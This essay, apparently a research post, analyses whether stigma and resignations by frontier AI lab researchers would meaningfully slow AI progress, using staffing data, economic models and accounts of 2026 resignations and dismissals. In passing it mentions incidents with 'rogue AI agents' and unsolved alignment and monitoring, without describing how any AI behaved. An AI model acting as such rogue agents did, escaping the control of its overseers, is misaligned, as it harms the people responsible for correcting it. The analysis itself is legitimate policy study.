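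People may not notice outside blame or may not want to admit that it affected them. A researcher looks better if she says she decided after reading an investigation than if she says her friends had become unpleasant. Critics may also have influenced leavers years earlier, by supplying arguments that only seemed convincing once something went wrong at work. Coxon, for example, read Bostrom about ten years before he resigned. That would still be persuasion, but much slower than campaigners would want.

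Disapproval inside the companies also seems quite mild. Coxon told New York Magazine that if everyone is polite enough, you can tell people on a video call that they are about to destroy the world, then say goodbye and hang up. He described staff at Anthropic who wrote essays arguing with each other and called themselves "ants" because they would take duller, lower-status jobs for the sake of the mission. People at a company like this can hear a lot of moral criticism without feeling they have to leave.

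Researchers who leave lose colleagues, computing power and inside information as well as money. Kokotajlo remembered one researcher comparing leaving to giving up a nationality, and asking who would protect him now that he was nobody. Coxon thought staying was also a way to cope with feeling powerless, because people feel a little safer when they can watch the next model in training.

Outsiders sometimes criticize researchers who leave. After Robinson's essay appeared, one person on X proposed that everyone who quits an AI company for reasons of conscience should have to disclose how many shares they own and have sold, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). Another critic joked that these people discover their moral compass once their grandchildren no longer need to work. The complaint has some basis, since a rich person can afford to resign. But researchers who are thinking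 of leaving will also read it, and may conclude that outsiders will condemn them whatever they do.

Staff who stay and speak frankly can also make their company look worse. When Hubinger and Marks agreed with Coxon, the writer Newport treated their honesty as a further reason to condemn Anthropic (*Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*). His reaction is understandable, because most people would be appalled if an airline's engineers said there was a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. But if employees expect this response, some will keep their estimates to themselves.

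### The July letter

Most employees who share these worries have stayed, and the largest group of them to speak up did so by signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signers when it appeared on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,324 a few days later, by Willison's count. Because people kept signing, news reports variously gave the total as more than 1,000, 1,200 or 1,300.

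The letter's signers warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, which could make AI improve faster than people can understand or control it. No company or country wants to slow down alone, so the signers want an international effort, with US support, to develop tools for slowing AI. They don't say when anyone should use them.

Amodei signed the letter, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Managers and staff were together asking somebody else to act, which made the letter an unusual kind of voice in Hirschman's terms rather than a revolt.

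But the letter may have changed what employees knew about each other. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at the start-up Thinking Machines, said he signed because it helped establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. He also wanted them to start designing ways to do so before the government got involved. A worried researcher would learn much more from a pledge to stop work on the next model if, say, 300 colleagues promised the same.

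Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further than the letter in September, writing that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He expected developers to slow down voluntarily, the Philadelphia Inquirer reported in *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). OpenAI had paused parts of its work on frontier models after the Hugging Face attack. But on 28 August it began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one, as Nolan reported, and it has so far carried on despite Pachocki's warning.

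### Why staff have leverage

A frontier AI company depends on a small number of people with rare skills. Suppose only 20 employees know how to keep a large training run from failing, and five of them threaten to leave over a political donation. The company could let them go, but it might need months to replace them, and a competitor would hire them within days and benefit from what they had learned. Giving in makes sense if the company values the five researchers more than the donation.

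The same reasoning limits what they can ask for. If the five demanded that the company stop training larger models, the company would lose far more by agreeing than by letting them leave. Staff can therefore expect to win more often on donations, lobbying and individual contracts than on whether to build the technology.

OpenAI's employees showed how powerful this leverage can be in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, unless the board resigned. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. The employees had mixed motives, since many were about to sell shares whose value depended on the company's survival. They also used their power to reinstate a chief executive whom the board no longer trusted, so we shouldn't assume that giving researchers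 more power would make companies more cautious.

In 2026 staff seem to have pushed the other way. Curi reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group after some researchers openly criticised it. Employees also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill on independent audits in California. Researchers at Anthropic complicated its attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

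Accounts differ on how much of this the researchers caused. One person close to the Trump administration complained that they had "neutered" OpenAI. But OpenAI says its policies follow from how quickly its technology is advancing, and Curi's sources at the companies say executives were also responding to safety incidents and public anger. A company that expects some regulation anyway also has a selfish reason to support the bills it can influence. The donation is probably the best evidence of staff influence, because researchers had criticised that group and Brockman could have given the money quietly. But dropping it was easy, since it saved him $25 million, which is less than OpenAI might have to pay to replace one star researcher.

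Outsiders may have more influence through researchers who stay than through direct pressure on their careers. Public anger gives executives a reason to listen, and researchers can then tell them which policies to change. Condemnation could therefore change a company's policies without making anyone leave.

This leverage may not last. It depends on companies needing a few human experts, and the July letter says the companies think they could be close to automating AI research. If they are right, researchers have limited time to make demands, which is a reason for those with doubts to speak up soon.

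### The three dismissals

In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It did not say what information they had mishandled.

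The researchers give a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and according to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

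Both accounts may be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while sincerely trying to help an outside investigator, and a company can enforce such a rule more readily against people who annoy it. Joshua Achiam, who had left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, said that safety researchers shouldn't have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, but he thought OpenAI had to explain what kind of information could justify such a serious step, according to 凤凰网.

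Uncertainty about the dismissals may affect the remaining staff more than the question of who was right. The dismissed researchers fear that what OpenAI said about them has discouraged open disagreement. An employee who doesn't know which conversation led to Korbak's dismissal will probably avoid several harmless ones, especially with outside evaluators, though she may still feel free to go on X and criticise a political donation. Robinson's resignation became public within days of the dismissals, but Bot Mutiny notes that the reporting on it did not connect the two.

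### Arrivals and departures

Far more people are joining frontier AI companies than are leaving in protest. OpenAI grew from about 1,000 employees to more than 3,000 in roughly a year, according to *Reflections on OpenAI*, by someone who worked there from May 2024 until mid-2025. The nine people in the table left three companies over more than three years, while OpenAI alone grew by that many people every two days, on average, during that year.

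The comparison exaggerates how easily the company could replace them, since many of the new employees work in sales or support and very few could do Coxon's job. But it makes it implausible that moral objections have left the companies short of staff in general. Robinson described himself as one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees after only three and a half years, as we'd expect at a company growing this fast.

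Most people who leave do so quietly. In *Reflections on OpenAI*, a former employee says that there was no personal drama behind his decision to leave and that he felt deeply conflicted about it. In 2025 the venture-capital firm SignalFire estimated that 67 percent of OpenAI's employees stayed for at least two years, compared with 80 percent at Anthropic, 78 percent at Google DeepMind and 64 percent at Meta. At that rate, about 330 of every 1,000 people OpenAI hired would leave within two years. Only a handful of those who leave publish a moral reason. Others may have one and keep it private, but even if one in ten of those leaving did, that would be 33 of the 1,000 hired.

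SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as in the opposite direction. Anthropic's reputation for caution probably attracted some of them, as it later attracted Coxon. But Anthropic's shares were also rising quickly, and it was much smaller than OpenAI, so it had fewer people to lose. The figures suggest that an engineer who is unhappy with one frontier company often goes to another. They predate the incidents of 2026, which may have changed how researchers compare the two companies.

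Even people who leave to start their own companies may come back. In January 2026, several members of Thinking Machines, which former OpenAI staff had founded, returned to OpenAI. Fortune (2026) described the problems such startups face, including a shortage of the chips needed to train large models and a lack of products to sell. A researcher who resigns on principle but still wants to study the most capable models will also have trouble finding somewhere else to do so.

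## Would departures slow AI?

The public resignations so far are too few to have slowed AI noticeably, but some critics hope for many more. The effect of a larger exit would depend on how many people left, how good they were, and how many of them the companies could replace. It would also depend on how much of their work could be done by computing power and AI systems, and on whether rival companies lost staff too.

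### A rough calculation

Suppose a company's research output depends equally on its staff and its computing power:

research output = √(staff × computing power)

If the company doubles both, its output doubles. If it doubles only one, output rises by about 41 percent. If 10 percent of its researchers leave and it replaces half of them with equally good people, its staff shrinks by 5 percent. Its output then falls by about 2.5 percent, because the square root of 0.95 is about 0.975. A year's research takes nine or ten days longer.

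The delay to AI itself would probably be shorter, because models also improve when companies train them with more computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power used for training has grown four- or fivefold a year, while better methods have cut the computing power needed for a given result by about two-thirds a year. On those figures, better methods account for roughly 40 percent of progress. If new chips kept arriving on schedule, the departures would delay a year's progress by about four days. Other estimates put the improvement in methods as high as tenfold a year, which would make the delay nearly six days.

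### People and computing power

The square root gives staff and computing power equal weight, which is only an assumption. Cunningham and colleagues explain how to estimate the weights from a company's budget. A company that spends its money well will hire until another dollar spent on staff helps as much as another dollar spent on chips. Losing 1 percent of its staff then reduces its output by roughly 1 percent multiplied by the share of its research budget spent on staff.

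A 2024 estimate put researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of training models. If labour is given a weight of a third instead of a half, the delay to research falls from nine or ten days to six. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) puts the weight much higher, at 0.8, which would make the delay about 15 days. So the delay from a modest exit doesn't depend much on the weight of labour, which economists are far from settling.

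A company can also use the salaries it saves to buy chips. In the example, staff and chips each take half the budget, so the money could buy 5 percent more computing power. That would shrink the delay to about half a day. In practice, chips are scarce and a company may have to wait months for them.

The effect of a very large exit depends more on how easily computing power can replace people. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In that time computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee, which suggests they were substituting computing power for people. The paper's first model gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. Anything above 1 means that one input can replace the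 other fairly easily.

But as models grow, testing an idea on a model close to the largest size takes more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many such experiments a company could run, instead of its raw computing power, the elasticity came out at about zero. The capacity to run more experiments would then be useless without more researchers, just as extra buses are useless without drivers.

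If the first estimate is right, a company that lost half its researchers would lose about 27 percent of its output, assuming researchers and computing power start with equal weights. If the second is right, a company with more ideas than it has the chips to test could lose some researchers without slowing down, while one with idle chips would lose output in proportion to the researchers it lost.

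We can't tell from the data which estimate to believe. There are 27 yearly observations, the headcounts include all employees rather than just researchers, and the computing figures are based on the assumption that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research and development computing power in 2024 for experiments and only 10 percent for final training runs.

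### Losing the best people

The calculation so far treats all researchers as equally good. Suppose instead that ten of the company's 1,000 researchers are each worth 11 ordinary ones, and so supply a tenth of the research effort. If those ten leave and ordinary researchers replace all of them, output falls by nearly 5 percent and a year's research takes about 18 days longer. Losing this 1 percent of the staff slows research almost twice as much as losing 10 percent did in the first example.

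*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares how German science was affected by the Nazis' dismissal of scientists and by Allied bombing of buildings and equipment. Losing 10 percent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the loss persisted in the long run. The same percentage loss of buildings and equipment reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. The dismissal of star scientists did much more harm, because stars attract other successful scientists.

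*War and Science in Ukraine* (Ganguli and Waldinger, 2023) likewise attributes most of the fall in Ukrainian research since the Russian invasion to the loss of people. However, AI companies depend more on chips than 1930s physics departments or most Ukrainian laboratories depended on equipment. The German scientists were also forced out, and many of their successors had to work under a dictatorship, so AI companies should find it easier to rebuild.

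Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, also think that the quality of a company's best researchers matters more than that of its median researcher. Critics who want to slow AI would therefore achieve more by persuading ten leading scientists than a hundred new graduates. But companies pay the most to keep their leading scientists, and those who resign from one frontier company often join another, which may hurt the old employer badly without slowing AI at all.

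### Are researchers replaceable?

Frontier companies have been growing so fast that they could quickly make up for a modest number of departures. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the companies' total staff doubled or tripled each year between 2023 and 2025. At that rate, a company that lost 5 percent of its staff would return to its previous size in two to four weeks. It would remain slightly smaller than planned, as if it had started hiring a few weeks late.

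Filling a researcher's post doesn't always replace the experience lost. If OpenAI fills a vacancy by hiring from Google, Google then has a vacancy, and the chain ends only when someone joins from outside the industry. That newcomer is the replacement for AI as a whole, but will often be less experienced than the person who left and may need months to learn the job. The loss is greatest when the person who left had led several of the largest training runs.

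But researchers who work in parallel often duplicate each other's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this effect, which economists call stepping on toes. Greenblatt and Lifland's assumptions imply that cutting a workforce by four-fifths, from 4,000 to 800, would reduce its combined effort by only about two-thirds. If the same discount applied in the first example, the delay would be about a week.

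### Rivals and a coordinated exit

If only one company loses researchers, the others can carry on at full speed. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top score in October 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI uses to combine many AI tests into one scale. Google's best model was close behind. If Anthropic had closed then, OpenAI's equally capable model would still have been available to the public.

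Companies outside the leading group are further behind, but not by years. The best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, scored about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. Organizations outside the leading group also have plenty of chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half.

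A coordinated exit would be very different. If half the researchers at every frontier company in the world left and nobody replaced them, output would fall by 29 percent and a year's research would take five months longer. The table shows how the delays change with how much research depends on staff.

| Weight of staff | 10% leave, half replaced | Ten leading researchers leave, ordinary ones replace them | Half leave every company, none replaced |
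| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-third | 6 days | 12 days | 95 days |
| One-half | 9 or 10 days | 18 days | 151 days |
| 0.8 | 15 days | 29 days | 271 days |

Nothing in the history of condemned professions suggests that stigma could cause an exit as large as the one in the last column. Researchers in different countries would have to face similar pressure, which is unlikely because surveys find much warmer attitudes to AI in China than in America. Employers would also value the remaining researchers far more and could offer them very large raises. A smaller coordinated exit is easier to imagine, for instance if researchers promised to leave only once enough colleagues had made the same promise.

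### When AI does the research

AI systems already do much of the work that departing researchers would leave behind. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with AI as they would have without it, though the company thinks the real gain was somewhat smaller. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

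AI is still much weaker at inventing new methods. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI agents to discover a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human technique's improvement, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Anthropic also says its researchers are still better than AI at choosing which problems to work on.

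Automation could make departures matter less or more. If AI does half the research labour and needs no supervision, losing 5 percent of the human staff removes only 2.5 percent of the labour, and the delay falls to about five days. But if AI needs a person to direct it, and a researcher directs four times as much work, her departure removes four times as much. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, research tasks complement each other, so a shortage of people for the tasks that only humans can do holds up everything else.

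The second effect could dominate for a while, but only as long as AI needs human judgement, and there are signs that AI will need less of it. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred the model's suggestion to what the researcher did 51 percent of the time for the best model in November 2025 and 64 percent for the best model in April 2026. The models improved quickly, though they may not have better judgement overall, because the test only covered moments when the human had done badly.

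Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI is to speeding up its own development without more staff or chips. They calculate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make research about 15 percent more productive. Taking the fourfold gain reported by Anthropic's staff at face value, they get about 9 percent a point since early 2025, and they think the figure is rising. If it passes 15 percent, AI progress could accelerate even if the companies stopped hiring. Critics who hope to slow AI by reducing the number of researchers may therefore have only a few years in which that could work.

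### Who would be left?

Departures that slow AI slightly could still make it more dangerous if the people who leave are the ones who worry most. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 researchers worry about catastrophic risk. If 100 of those 300 leave and the company hires 50 unworried replacements, the worried share falls from 30 percent to about 21 percent (200 of 950). Most of this fall comes from who leaves, since the share would still drop below 23 percent if the replacements were as likely to be worried as the original staff.

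A reader made this argument before most of the campaigns began, in an email published in Marginal Revolution's *A brief observation on AGI risk and employee selection (from my email)*. The reader warned that a stigma would discourage "prosocial and thoughtful" people from entering the field and leave it to worse people. Higher pay would have a similar effect, since it is more likely to keep people who have few objections to the work.

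In August 2026, two users of the online forum LessWrong argued about this trade. The first thought critics were asking people to give up a lot of safety to avoid a little progress in capabilities. He expected the average replacement to be "a tiny bit less competent and a lot less risk-aware". If many worried people had quit earlier, he thought, the recent incidents with rogue AI agents would have happened about a year later, at companies that cared less about safety and disclosed less. He guessed that shaming researchers would slow AI by 1 percent and reduce the field's awareness of the risks by 10 percent. His guess is close to the example, where output falls by 2.5 percent and the worried share by nine percentage points.

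The second user replied that this was the wrong comparison, because people who leave can spend the same effort opposing the company from outside. He thought Daniel Kokotajlo had done more good by quitting OpenAI than he could have by staying. That may be true, but Kokotajlo is one of the best-known people to have left. The hundredth person to resign with a warning will get much less attention than the first, and most people who leave won't become campaigners. Someone who has inside knowledge and is willing to speak out would probably do more good by leaving than a quiet engineer whose main contribution is to object in meetings.

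He also replied that safety work can itself speed up AI, as he thought reinforcement learning from human feedback had done. An OpenAI employee said he had pledged not to work on improving that technique, and had kept the pledge despite many opportunities to break it. The first user answered that future safety techniques would also improve capabilities, so anyone who refused any work that improved capabilities would have no influence on safety. The second user agreed that the two were hard to separate, but concluded that society should slow down both.

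Departures can reduce or increase the amount of safety research a company does before its next model is ready, depending on who leaves. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 researchers work on safety and 900 on capabilities, and that all of the safety researchers and 200 of the capabilities researchers are worried. If a third of the worried people in each group leave, 100 in total, and the company replaces half of them, safety research slows by about 9 percent and capabilities research by about 2 percent. By the time the next model is ready, the company has done about 7 percent less safety research than it would have done without the departures. If all 100 leave from capabilities teams instead, and half are again replaced, it has done about 3 percent more.

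AI may be able to do some of the work of safety researchers who leave. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. The best of these methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But the agents could check their progress against existing tests. Nobody has tests like these for the hardest safety problems, such as supervising a system that understands its work better than its supervisors do, so losing human researchers would matter more there.

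The second user ended by saying he didn't want to shame only the conscientious. He wanted a push by the whole of society, with regulation and a public convinced that AI is harmful, and compared it to the campaign against nuclear power. Such a push wouldn't change the mix of researchers if it drove out the same proportion of each group. If 10 percent of the worried and 10 percent of the unworried left, the worried share would stay at 30 percent. His opponent didn't object to the wider campaign, only to discouraging people who care about AI risk from working in the field.

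But the first people to respond to a society-wide push would probably be those who already have doubts. The nuclear comparison also suggests that researchers' careers may not be the best target. Opponents of nuclear power worked mostly through licensing, lawsuits and elections, helped by accidents and rising costs, and didn't need nuclear engineers to resign.

### Slowing AI without resignations

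Public disapproval could slow AI more by restricting computing power than by reducing staff. In the square-root formula, losing 5 percent of either has the same effect on research, but less computing power also means smaller training runs. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the world's stock of AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If that growth stopped for six months, companies would have about 45 percent less computing power than planned. Departures would slow research as much only if 45 percent of their researchers left and were not replaced.

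Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that developers had cancelled $85 billion worth of projects in three years. Some of that capacity will probably be built in places with less opposition. Opponents may also be worried about noise and electricity bills, so a cancelled project doesn't necessarily show stigma against AI researchers. Still, none of the resignations has had such a visible effect on the industry's plans.

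Stigma among investors would affect spending on both staff and chips. If a company had 5 percent less to spend on each, its output would fall by 5 percent and a year's research would take 19 days longer, twice the delay in the first example. Frontier companies are exposed to this because they fund much of their spending with outside investment rather than revenue. But so far, investors have shown little sign of moral discomfort.

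A change of company policy could also slow AI more than a modest number of departures would. Postponing one large training run by a month would cause a longer delay than losing a tenth of the staff. Nolan (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause in AI development even as it prepared to sell shares to the public. The company wanted the whole industry to pause because a pause by Anthropic alone would mostly have helped its rivals.

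These routes become more important as AI takes over research. A company that needs few researchers is little affected by their disapproval, but it still needs chips, electricity, money and permission to operate. Laws can also bind every company in a country, including those whose staff feel no shame. Departures might help pass such laws, since former employees can tell legislators things that outsiders can't. But pressure on company policy often comes from worried staff who stay, and a campaign that persuades them to leave weakens that pressure.
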